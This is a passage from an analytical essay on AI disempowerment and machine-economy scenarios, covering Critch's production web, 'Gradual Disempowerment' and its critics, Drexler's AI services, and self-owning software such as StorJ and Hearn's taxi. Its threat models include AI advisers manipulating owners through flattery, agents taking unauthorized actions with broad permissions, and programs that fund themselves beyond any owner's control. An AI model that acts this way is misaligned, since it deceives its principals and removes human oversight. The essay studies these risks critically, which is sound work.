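An investor who wants people to flourish could still buy shares in the faster firms and spend the dividends on people. Critch expected investors to do this and thought the danger would spread as a result, because their money would multiply firms that pursued only growth. He expected these firms to cooperate easily because they would all have the same simple goal. Christiano asked for a concrete case, and questioned why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese competitor when giving away its advantages would make it lose ground. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. They might, but obedient firms working for human owners could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why firms that pursue only growth would win. The early race can hurt an investor who owns shares in the faster firms only if those firms stop paying their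 shareholders.

### Misaligned firms, failed bargaining or both

Failed bargaining can do serious harm by itself. Suppose ten automated companies take cooling water from the same aquifer, and each obeys its owners perfectly. Each company gains by pumping more, and the wells run dry in a nearby town whose residents may own no shares in any of the companies. Something similar already happens with fisheries and greenhouse gases, without AI.

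Getting from there to extinction is much harder if the machines are honest and obedient, because their owners need water and air too. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument about governments in the comments. Reliable AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. Those leaders already regulate companies for far less serious reasons, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Shulman thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he considered it unlikely. Critch was more pessimistic. He estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates from 2021, not derived from a model.

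Misaligned firms could also be fairly harmless if people were good at bargaining. Governments that knew the software was unreliable could agree to keep it out of important jobs until someone fixed it. Rohin Shah, who summarized Critch's and Christiano's stories for an alignment research newsletter, concluded that neither story would be very plausible if people solved either problem, and Critch agreed.

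So the full story needs both failures. Misalignment explains how a firm could let its own shareholders starve, while failed bargaining explains why boards would hand such a firm over to software they couldn't trust and not take it back in time. The misalignment is easier to see in the 2023 version, because a firm that seeks size and status for their own sake is already doing something its shareholders didn't ask for.

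The remedies in Critch and Russell's paper are mostly about bargaining. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and medicine, where small amounts of lead can do widespread harm that nobody notices in a single meal. Companies would report their use of computing power, much as they now report their use of money. One or more institutions would monitor how automated systems interact across the world and judge whether people could still redirect them or shut them down.

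tkgilbert thinks that governments may also need new grounds for using antitrust law against AI firms. This fits awkwardly with Critch's complaint that antitrust law stops boards from agreeing to slow down. One way out would be for governments to set the common speed limit themselves, so that the boards didn't have to make a private deal. Even then, one country's limit might not be enough. Critch and Russell warn that rules which only some places adopt may decide where harmful algorithms run and do nothing to stop them.

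## The misaligned economy in "Gradual Disempowerment"

In Critch's production web, firms eventually let their own shareholders starve. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025, describes how people could lose influence over the economy without any firm going to that extreme. It argues that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them as workers and customers. If AI takes over the work and then much of the spending, firms can keep pursuing profit as they do now but have less and less reason to make what people want.

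### Spending and wages

According to "Gradual Disempowerment", consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP today, and workers receive about 60% of the income the economy generates. So households buy most of what the economy makes and get most of their money by working.

Consumer spending would not necessarily collapse without wages. Suppose the economy produces 100, workers receive 60 and spend 90% of it, and owners receive 40 and spend 40% of it. Consumer spending is then 54 + 16 = 70. If owners received all 100 and still spent 40% of their income, consumer spending would be 40. That is a much smaller share of output, but people would still do all of the spending, and if output had tripled in the meantime, they would spend 120. Many former workers might have nothing, but the economy would still be in grade (a).

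The two figures haven't moved together in the past either. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats labour's share as remarkably stable. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models demand when firms adopt AI quickly, shows a US government measure of that share falling by about 19% from its 1960 peak. Over the same period, consumer spending rose from about 61% of GDP to about 68%. The figures do show how much most households could lose if nobody replaces their lost wages.

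### Four reasons to stop hiring people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes four incentives for firms to replace people with AI. The first, competitive pressure, pushes firms to automate managers' decisions as well as labour, as in Critch's production web.

AI is also easy to copy. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, but a firm with one capable AI system can run as many copies of it as its computers can support.

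Gaps in regulation give employers another reason to choose software over workers. Employers must follow rules on minimum pay, safety and social insurance, but few comparable rules apply to software. Suppose an employee earns $50,000 and costs her firm $60,000 after payroll taxes. The firm would replace her with software that costs $55,000, even though that is more than her salary.

The fourth incentive is to invest less in human skills. If students expect software to read X-rays by the time they qualify, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will buy the software. The students' expectation can then come true even if they overestimated the software. Edhan and Hellman found something similar with savings. In their model, investors who expect wages to shrink may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having.

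None of these incentives gives a firm a reason to get rid of its shareholders, and critics have focused on this gap in the paper's argument.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Most might afford things that only the wealthy have today, but their purchases would be too small a share of total spending to influence what industry builds next. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities such as food and housing.

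Edhan and Hellman's model can produce both patterns in wages. It combines human labour $L$ and artificial labour $\Lambda$ into a single quantity:

$$M = \left[(1-\beta)\,a^{\theta}L^{\rho} + \beta\Lambda^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tasks that AI performs, $a^\theta$ is the boost that AI gives to people in the remaining tasks, and $\rho$ describes how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. In an invented example, $L = 1$, $\rho = ½$, there is no boost, and equipment grows in step with $M$ so that the price of a unit of labour stays the same.

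| Tasks automated | Artificial labour | People's share of all pay for labour | Total wages of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 100 | 9% | 2.75 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

A hundredfold increase in artificial labour makes workers more than five times richer, while their share of income falls from half to an eleventh. If AI then takes over nearly all their remaining tasks, their wages drop to a fifth of their original level. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, and wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. An accountant could live on her wages if the computing power to do an hour of her work cost $40, but not if it cost $2.

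Whether people can buy necessities depends on prices as well as wages. Suppose a family will pay at most 50 cents for a unit of electricity to heat its home, while a data centre earns $2 from the same unit. If electricity is scarce, the data centre outbids the family. The family goes cold even though nobody intends it, and even if gadgets get cheaper. The paper's absolute version requires this to happen with land and energy generally, faster than new supply can bring prices down and without governments reserving any for people.

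Average wages might give little warning, because in Edhan and Hellman's model automation can reduce the number of jobs and total wages while the average income in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

### Machines that serve institutions

In Christiano's stories, AI systems pursue measurable goals that differ from what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require any single AI system to be misaligned in that way. The AI systems used by banks and ministries can do exactly what those institutions want. But the institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A bank that mistreats its staff and customers, for example, loses them. Once AI does the work, the bank has less need to treat anyone well, even if its aims haven't changed.

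The paper also explains why politics and culture might fail to correct the economy. Governments can tax and regulate firms, but they also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its staff from AI has less to fear from discontented citizens. People who have lost their economic power also have less money for campaigns, newspapers and lawsuits, while AI-run firms have more. Culture shapes what voters ask for, and if AI produces most of what people read and watch, they may come to see handing decisions to AI as normal or even admirable.

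Relying on one of these systems to repair another can make things worse. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income, people can live on it, but they then depend on the state for money that used to come from many employers. Like Critch, whose work it discusses, "Gradual Disempowerment" holds that competition could lead people to an outcome none of them wanted. It adds an account of why the institutions that might have stopped this would weaken at the same time. It cites Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" on the possibility of AI systems owning themselves.

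### Human owners with good advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who had examined Christiano's stories with Carlier, makes the strongest case against the economic argument. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but asks why AI systems would own anything. If they don't, all income goes to human owners of capital, whose AI advisers can invest it as well as anyone else's. If AI systems earn wages, copying may push those wages down to running costs, as in Hanson's em economy, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50%.

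Davidson also denies that competition would push owners to give up their property, because an owner who tells her AI to make as much money as possible and never checks on it can move as fast as a company with no owner. He therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the wealth and power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

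Kulveit replied in the comments that buying a share of the whole economy is hard while technology is transforming it. A co-author gave the example that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader pointed out that such rules would also keep out most AI systems. This seems right, so the example supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated wealth better than it supports the paper's forecast.

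Kulveit's second reply was that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson objected that this is already true today. Kulveit answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. This is a good answer because it shows why losing property would be much more serious in an economy without wages, though it doesn't show that people will lose it.

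Kulveit also questioned whether formal ownership would still mean control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king long ago lost his say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that kings didn't lose that power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline, though later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight.

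Another co-author described a case in which no AI disobeys. An owner might accept a deal in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes over her domain and does as it likes. If enough owners accept such deals, those who refuse may fall behind before the hundred years are up. Davidson thought this still involved misalignment, since the owner could have handed over to an AI that shared her aims. But she may not care what happens after her death, or an AI that shares her aims may be less profitable.

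The argument that competition will hold down AI wages has a weakness too. One commenter noted that competition is also supposed to hold down companies' profits, yet some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead. AI systems might also blur the line between consumption and investment. If an AI running a firm buys bigger computers for its own benefit, it can record them as business equipment. It would then avoid a tax on AI income, and the purchase would look like any other reinvestment, whoever it was meant to benefit.

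Davidson tried to build a better version of the scenario, in which people can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own aims. People who profit from this adopt beliefs that excuse it, and they ignore truthful AI advisers or stop using them. He found this version coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could be working on better alignment in the meantime. It also relies on misaligned AI, which the original paper tried to do without.

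*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that the law give AI systems corporations to act through, called A-corps, which people would own. It answers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by pointing out that the money from automation has to go somewhere. The proposal's weakness is the one Davidson's critics found in his argument, that a legal owner may understand little of what the company does.

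Kulveit returned to the dispute in February 2026 with the essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. He complains that economists usually assume secure property, human consumers and people with fairly stable wishes, and that advanced AI could undermine all of these. He thinks that if an AI system owns capital and spends it on its own goals, economists should count that as consumption. He compares people in such an economy to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what the children want by taking them somewhere new.

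Kulveit also calculates that if an analysis rests on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct if the assumptions are independent, but a conclusion can still be true when one of the assumptions behind it is false. The same calculation would also count at least as much against his own scenario, which links the economy, politics and culture.

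### People who fight back

Petr Jedlička raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, lost wages weaken politics, and weaker politics protects wages less, but nobody organizes a strike, founds a party or smashes a data centre. He finds it hard to reconcile with history that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

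Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could slow, divert or reverse the trends that the scenarios extend into the future.

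This is a fair criticism of how the scenario handles people, but the paper's own reasoning makes it less reassuring. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Opposition therefore has the most leverage early on, when firms and armies still depend on people but most people have little to complain about. By the time the losses are obvious, people may have less leverage. Davidson thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, and he may be right, provided they respond while they still have that leverage.

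### Models and measurements

Researchers have begun to model parts of the economic claim. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) studies an economy in which people and AI systems buy and sell independently. It concludes that, in any equilibrium, the most powerful AI systems bring no economic benefit to people or to weaker AI.

The paper uses Markov chains, which describe how something moves between states at fixed rates. A simple chain for money shows how such a result can arise. If people spend a fraction $p$ of their money on AI services each month, and AI systems spend a fraction $q$ of theirs on what people sell, people's share of all money settles at

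$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 5%, people end up with a fifth of the money. If AI systems buy nothing from people, $q$ is zero and people's share shrinks by 20% a month, to about 7% of its starting value after a year. People can stop this only by no longer buying from AI, but then they gain nothing from AI. Dividends would also count towards $q$, so if AI firms pay 5% of their money each month to human shareholders, people's share again settles at a fifth, even though AI systems buy nothing from them. A chain like this therefore supports the disempowerment argument only if AI systems keep what they earn.

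*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a different failure, closer to Christiano's. AI systems use real resources to make things that score well on measurable proxies but don't give people what they intended. Measured output soars while its usefulness collapses, which the paper calls a "Hollow Economy". Among the forces it identifies that could prevent this is AI that falls back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check the results.

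Evidence from actual use of AI is much more limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs or making value judgments and decisions for them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that trained its AI on ratings alone could make the problem worse.

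The study connects this to *Gradual Disempowerment* through competition. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their decisions drift away from what their human members value, important work will drift away from those values too. However, the study measured individual conversations and didn't test whether such teams win business or how that affects an economy.

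### A tax on AI use

Governments have a practical reason to tax AI, which is that they now rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood calculate the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, and about 5% when it is 95%.

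In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that companies use to measure and bill language model use. With a 10% tax, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without data centres would benefit too. The cloud company that runs the model would check the provider's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself.

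The tax would cover only final consumption, so a family would pay it on a chatbot, but a steel firm would not pay it on the AI that orders its trucks. This makes sense for an economy that serves households, because it doesn't discourage investment. But it would do little about a closed production loop, since firms that sold only to one another would owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues limit the proposal to a stage in which people are still the main consumers, and they regard an economy where AI does most of the consuming as an extreme forecast.

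*Gradual Disempowerment* lists taxes on AI as a possible response but calls them stopgaps. A tax gives people an income without making the economy depend on them, and a government funded by AI revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens. Irwin and colleagues share this worry and want the tax passed while governments still have an incentive to pass it.

Davidson suggests making people less dependent on the state. The government would use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Someone with $100,000 invested at 5% would receive $5,000 a year without a new decision from parliament. But if she spent the whole return every year, her capital would never grow. In an economy that grew by 5% a year, her share of the total would fall by more than nine-tenths in fifty years. The rule would therefore protect her income but not her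 influence, unless it also required her to reinvest part of the return.

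## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In most accounts of a machine economy, an AI system runs a firm and keeps deciding to expand it. The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that advanced AI has to take this form. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world where AI can do every task people can do, but no single system has aims of its own.

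Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology, where he came to recommend factories that build things atom by atom rather than tiny machines that copy themselves. Richard Ngo discussed his AI proposal with him several times before writing a critical essay, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo sees a clear parallel between AI services and the factories, since both give people the output without their having to build something that multiplies or improves itself.

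### AI research as a set of tasks

Drexler starts from how people make AI. When a company wants a better translation program, its researchers collect text, choose a design, train several versions, test them and release the best, rather than wait for the old program to improve itself. If advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, they will also let people automate these research tasks, which will bring further advances.

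In Drexler's version, this feedback happens across a whole industry, not inside one system that rewrites its own code, as many writers had expected. One program searches for better network designs, another finds better training methods, and a third tests the results. None of them needs to modify itself or have information about what the finished product is for. He calls the outcome comprehensive AI services, meaning a full range of AI services that includes developing new ones.

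This leaves room for agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. A self-driving car is an agent, but its manufacturer handles the learning by gathering experience from all its cars, training a new version, testing it and sending it to every car. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a car that drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century, while a fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about a thousand times a year. The car acts independently on the road, but its manufacturer treats it as one product among others, and it would drive worse if it had to learn everything from its own trips.

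Drexler thought somebody would probably build more ambitious agents, if only because so many researchers had dreamed of it, and he saw no sharp line between a safe service and a dangerous agent. But he claimed that such agents would add little of value, because services could already do anything an agent could. He also expected capable services to come first, so people could use them to detect and contain an agent that went wrong.

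### What makes a service bounded

A bounded service performs a defined task with limited time and resources and keeps no aims afterwards. A translation program, for example, receives a sentence, returns a translation and stops. More knowledge of chemistry or history would improve its translations but would not give it any other task.

Drexler bases this on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He points out that a highly intelligent machine could therefore have a small goal that it completes within hours. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that such a machine could pursue something worthless, such as making paperclips.

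However, limiting a system's resources matters as much as defining its task narrowly. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine that aimed only to play the best possible game of chess might have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

To see how such a limit works, suppose that a translation's errors cost the customer $4/x$ dollars when the program spends $x$ dollars on computing. If the developers train the program only to reduce errors, more computing always helps. If they also charge it for the computing, it has to minimize

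$$\frac{4}{x} + x$$

which is lowest at $x = 2$. Even a far more intelligent program would gain nothing by spending a third dollar. Drexler concludes that strong optimization can make a system safer, because activities that don't help with the task waste resources. But this works only if the program's score includes the real costs. If the program could use somebody else's computers for nothing, it would again have a reason to take more.

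In a machine economy, it also matters who owns the earnings. A translation program may bring in a million dollars a year, but the money belongs to the company that runs it, so the program can't spend it on more copies of itself. This limit comes from property law rather than the program's design, so good engineering alone can't guarantee it.

### Building a heat pump factory

Drexler describes how services could share out a large engineering project. His description is general, but it would apply to a company that wants to build a factory for household heat pumps. A conversational service asks the owners what they want and turns their answers into a specification, for example at least 90,000 pumps a year for no more than $80 million. Design services generate thousands of layouts, and others simulate and score them. Separate critics look for fire hazards, parts that are hard to get and likely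 complaints from neighbours. Suppose four layouts remain:

| Layout | Cost | Pumps per year | Noise at the nearest house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | 100,000 | 45 decibels |
| B | $75 million | 140,000 | 45 decibels |
| C | $70 million | 90,000 | 50 decibels |
| D | $78 million | 100,000 | 35 decibels |

The software can discard C, because A is cheaper, quieter and more productive. The choice among A, B and D depends on how much people care about money, quiet and output. Drexler therefore wants advisory systems to present the remaining options and let people choose.

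After the owners choose, procurement services order materials, other services schedule the building work, and control software later runs the machines from second to second. People still decide at several points:

- The owners decide what to make and how much to spend.
- They choose the layout, and the local authority decides whether to allow it.
- An inspector decides whether the factory may open.
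- The owners decide each year whether to expand it, change it or close it.

Drexler considers finding out what people want part of the design work, so he doesn't regard such decisions as delays. He adds that the law requires human oversight of medical research anyway.

An adviser could still make the owners' choice meaningless by manipulating them. Suppose a plan would earn them $10 million, and a plain explanation has a 50% chance of persuading them to accept it, while flattery has a 90% chance. If developers score the adviser on the average gain it brings about, flattery scores $9 million and the plain explanation $5 million. If they score it only on how well accepted plans turn out, both score $10 million and flattery has no advantage. Drexler recommends the second method. But he also expects that developers competing for customers may end up selling the adviser people like best, even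 when its advice is harmful. This is the problem in Christiano's stories, and here it affects the decisions that are supposed to keep people in control.

### Skill without appetite

The layout service's task ends once it has produced a drawing. If the owners then cancel the heat pump factory, the service doesn't look for another investor. In the dispute about Tugan-Baranovsky's scheme, Rosa Luxemburg asked why anyone would keep ordering coal to make iron and iron to mine coal. A bounded service never places such an order on its own behalf, however good it is at mining, so demand still has to start with a person or an organization that people set up.

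In other scenarios, machines that can expand do so because they have a trait that Drexler leaves out. Hanson's ems have human motives, and the machines in Ely and Szentes's model copy themselves. In Drexler's model, developers decide how many copies of a service to run, and they drop versions that waste resources, at least when they notice the waste.

A large group of services might still act together like one ambitious agent. Drexler thinks people can easily prevent this by using many different services that compete with and criticize one another, because a single honest critic can expose a deception. If each of ten critics has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand.

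Such an economy would be in grade (a), with machines working for human owners and buyers, though perhaps only a few of them.

### Orders that lead to more orders

Drexler expects services to buy from one another, since a complex service uses many narrower ones. The layout service might pay a simulation service, which pays a computing company, which pays for electricity. Most sales would then meet intermediate demand, as in today's supply chains. Whether such a chain ends with a household depends on who places the first order.

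The first order could come from a standing instruction. Alexander's example involves a steel firm and a mining robot firm. One service could contract to deliver ten tonnes of steel by Friday, and another to turn it into a robot by the Friday after. Both finish their work and stop. A scheduling program then repeats the orders, making them a little larger each time because the robots have mined more ore than it took to replace them. Every task has a deadline and a budget, and no service has an aim that outlasts its contract, but the stock of robots can still grow without limit.

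Drexler recognizes much of this. He compares the expansion of such systems to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light. Programs that earn money tend to get more computing power, and programs that people find useful survive, although no program plans either result. He adds that theft and fraud can also bring in resources. Companies that use bounded services may pursue growth as hard as ever. Drexler insists that an economy with such tendencies doesn't have a will of its own. This is a good answer to Land, who treats capital as an intelligence, but a weaker one to Critch, whose production web requires only that firms keep responding to competitive pressure.

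The model also doesn't specify who would own the services. They would work equally well if they belonged to a cooperative, a monopoly or one of Stross's companies that own each other in a circle. Drexler mentions that people might build AI agents simply to make as much money as possible. He thinks these agents would pose particularly difficult problems and leaves them for further study.

Drexler accepts that competition will force people to hand over their decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where fractions of a second matter. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they depend more on quality than on speed. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a manager in a hurry can pick one within minutes.

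How much a human decision costs depends on how fast everything around it moves. If people take $d$ days to decide, and the services then work for $w$ days before they need another decision, the fraction of time the project spends waiting is

$$\frac{d}{d+w}$$

If owners take two days to make a decision after every 90 days of work, the decision takes up about 2% of the time. If faster services finish the same work in two days, the decision takes up half the time, and if they finish it in a tenth of a day, it takes up 95%. A rival that skips the decision can then do twenty times as much. Drexler's solution is for people to approve a broad strategy in advance so that the services can respond quickly to events. This works, but each approval then covers more decisions that no person reviews. A board could move in small steps from approving strategies to dropping its checks altogether, as the boards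 in Critch's production web do.

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody removes them, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. But in business, shareholders often replace managers whose company is falling behind, and if careful human decisions are slowing the company down, they may choose a successor who makes fewer such decisions.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

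The dispute is older than Drexler's report. AI researchers had long distinguished a "tool", which gives an answer and stops, from an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. In a 2016 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would displace tools because customers would prefer them, since a person who approves every step is slow and expensive. The essay also argued that agents would become more intelligent. A system that can decide which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem should learn faster and think better than one that passively receives its data. So even developers who wanted only a better tool might have reason to build an agent.

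Scott Alexander reviewed *Reframing Superintelligence* on Slate Star Codex in 2019, three years after he wrote about the ascended economy. He compared Drexler's view to the way evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can. Alexander found this persuasive and wondered why he hadn't thought of it. But he expected that there would eventually be pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, and he said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

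He also wondered whether intelligence can exist without agency, since even looking at a scene involves deciding where to look. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense about the world. Slate Star Codex reports Drexler's answer that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it works may still be a service. That seems right by definition, but it makes a "service" much harder to distinguish from the agents that worried Bostrom. Alexander reached no firm conclusion.

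Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising that impression. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

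Ngo thought there would be pressure to take choices away from humans too. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has no reason to keep her and may let the system act for itself, with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. This is a large concession, because a company with that goal and no human manager is close to Alexander's ascended battery company.

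These arguments weaken Drexler's case that people would keep making the important decisions, because they give both developers and customers reasons to prefer systems that act without asking. They don't show that an agent would come to own anything.

### What Drexler changed

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written four years after the report, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many uses. According to the essay, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Later developments have supported Ngo on this point, since one language model can now translate, summarize, write software and answer medical questions.

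Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected more specialized systems, but he argued that general ability makes specialization easier because a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role. For example, a company can adapt one to prepare tax returns by giving it instructions and extra training. He also conceded that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He warned that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous one. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of systems with separate roles.

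Drexler's later writing keeps to this position. He introduces a June 2025 essay in his online series, *AI Prospects*, with the remark that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model might, for example, talk to the customer and pass each part of the job to a specialist. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, calls AI "a resource, not a thing". This usefully corrects stories that treat "the AI" as a single character, but a company can still use a resource to build an agent.

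### AI products in 2025 and 2026

Much of the AI that companies sell today fits the services model. Customers buy help with particular tasks, such as programming, translation, transcription or customer support. Developers offer large models for hard problems and small, cheap ones for routine work, and some products choose between them automatically. Learning is mostly centralized, as Drexler expected. Models don't normally retrain themselves while working for customers, who get improvements when the developer releases a new version. Developers also use AI in their own research, for example to produce training data, write code and grade results.

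However, many of these services are versions of a few foundation models, which makes it harder to rely on critics. If the service that designs a factory and the ten services that check the design all come from the same model, they may all miss the same flaw, and then ten critics are hardly better than one. Drexler answers that developers can make copies of a model differ through extra training and different instructions. They can, but different instructions won't necessarily remove an error that the model learned in its original training.

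Long-running agents with broad permissions depart most from Drexler's model. Companies now sell agents that work for hours, run commands on a customer's computer, read email, browse the web and start other agents. Their permissions matter more than how long they work, since Drexler's model allows for long tasks that come to an end, such as building a factory over several years. A layout service can only return a drawing, but an agent with access to the company's purchasing account can order the steel. The agent's budget is then only as secure as the controls on that account. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents took actions that nobody had authorized.

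Users often have practical reasons for granting such permissions. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and each request takes three minutes to check, its user spends two hours a day on approvals. She may soon start approving requests without reading them, or choose a setting that lets the agent continue without asking. This supports Gwern's argument that customers will prefer agents, even without pressure from rival companies or impatient shareholders. It is also a problem for Drexler's menu of options, because people may choose without reading the options.

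Drexler's model still describes the ownership of these agents fairly well. They normally work for a customer who sets the task, pays for the computing and can stop paying. An agent that paid for its own computing with its own money would not depend on a customer in this way.

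## Programs designed to own themselves

A customer can stop one of Drexler's services by no longer paying for its computing, but in 2011 users of a Bitcoin forum discussed software that would pay for its own. *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) quotes the programmer Gregory Maxwell's idea for a file storage program called StorJ. People would pay it to keep files online, and it would spend the money on server space. To copy itself to a new server, it would ask people to write the instructions. It couldn't tell good instructions from bad ones, so whoever wrote them would also have to fund the copy and would lose money by cheating.

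StorJ would have been a self-owning agent, meaning software that controls its own funds and pays its own running costs, with no person entitled to its profits.

### How a program can hold money

Banks open accounts for people and organizations, not for programs, but a program can use a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep jointly, following common rules to agree on each new entry, so no single company can block a payment or change the record. Spending money from a Bitcoin address requires a secret number called a private key. The network checks only that the key is right, so a program with the key can pay as easily as a person can. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features that matter for AI.

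A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out when the conditions in its code are met. For example, two people betting on tomorrow's weather could each pay $10 into a contract, which would send the $20 to the winner after a data service reported the weather. Ethereum, a blockchain that the programmer Vitalik Buterin and others launched in 2015, runs smart contracts and has its own currency, ether.

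### Hearn's self-owning taxi

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, spoke at Edinburgh's Turing Festival in August 2013. According to *THE FUTURE OF MONEY* (Duivestein, 2014), he explained how machines could use the blockchain to become economic agents. His best-known example is a driverless taxi that owns itself, which he described in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*.

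In Hearn's scenario, a passenger's phone requests prices from nearby taxis, and the passenger chooses one and pays in a digital currency. The taxi spends the fare on fuel, insurance and maintenance. It also hires programmers to improve its software, and tries each update on half its rides before keeping it. Taxis with money left over pool it to order a new car from a factory. The new car competes with them for passengers but pays them part of its profits until it has repaid what Hearn called a "birth loan".

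Suppose a taxi takes $250 a day in fares and spends $200. Ten such taxis together save $500 a day and can buy a $30,000 car after 60 days. If the new car repays them $25 a day, it pays off its debt in a little over three years. But Hearn also wanted the taxis to keep their profits low. If each saved only $10 a day and a new car repaid $5, the loan would take more than sixteen years to repay. Few taxis run that long, so taxis with such low profits would have trouble multiplying.

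Hearn's taxi carries human passengers, and much of the money they pay goes to human mechanics and programmers. It doesn't fit any of the three grades because it has no human owner but still needs human buyers. If those buyers disappear, it parks and switches itself off for a while, or drives to another city to look for work. Eventually it runs out of fuel and becomes scrap. A loss of customers couldn't stop the factories in Dick's "Autofac", since nobody paid for their goods.

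David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that big fleets would outcompete self-owning taxis because they can buy cars and supplies more cheaply. Hearn's taxi would pay no shareholders, but a fleet that saved $20 a day per car by buying in bulk could pay its shareholders that $20 and still match the taxi's fares. Hearn called his idea a thought experiment and expected companies such as Google and Uber to dominate the roads.

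### Buterin's company without managers

Robots had replaced factory workers but not managers. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether software could replace the managers instead. He imagined a company whose mission is written in code. It would earn money, pay people for tasks it couldn't do, and find computers to run on.

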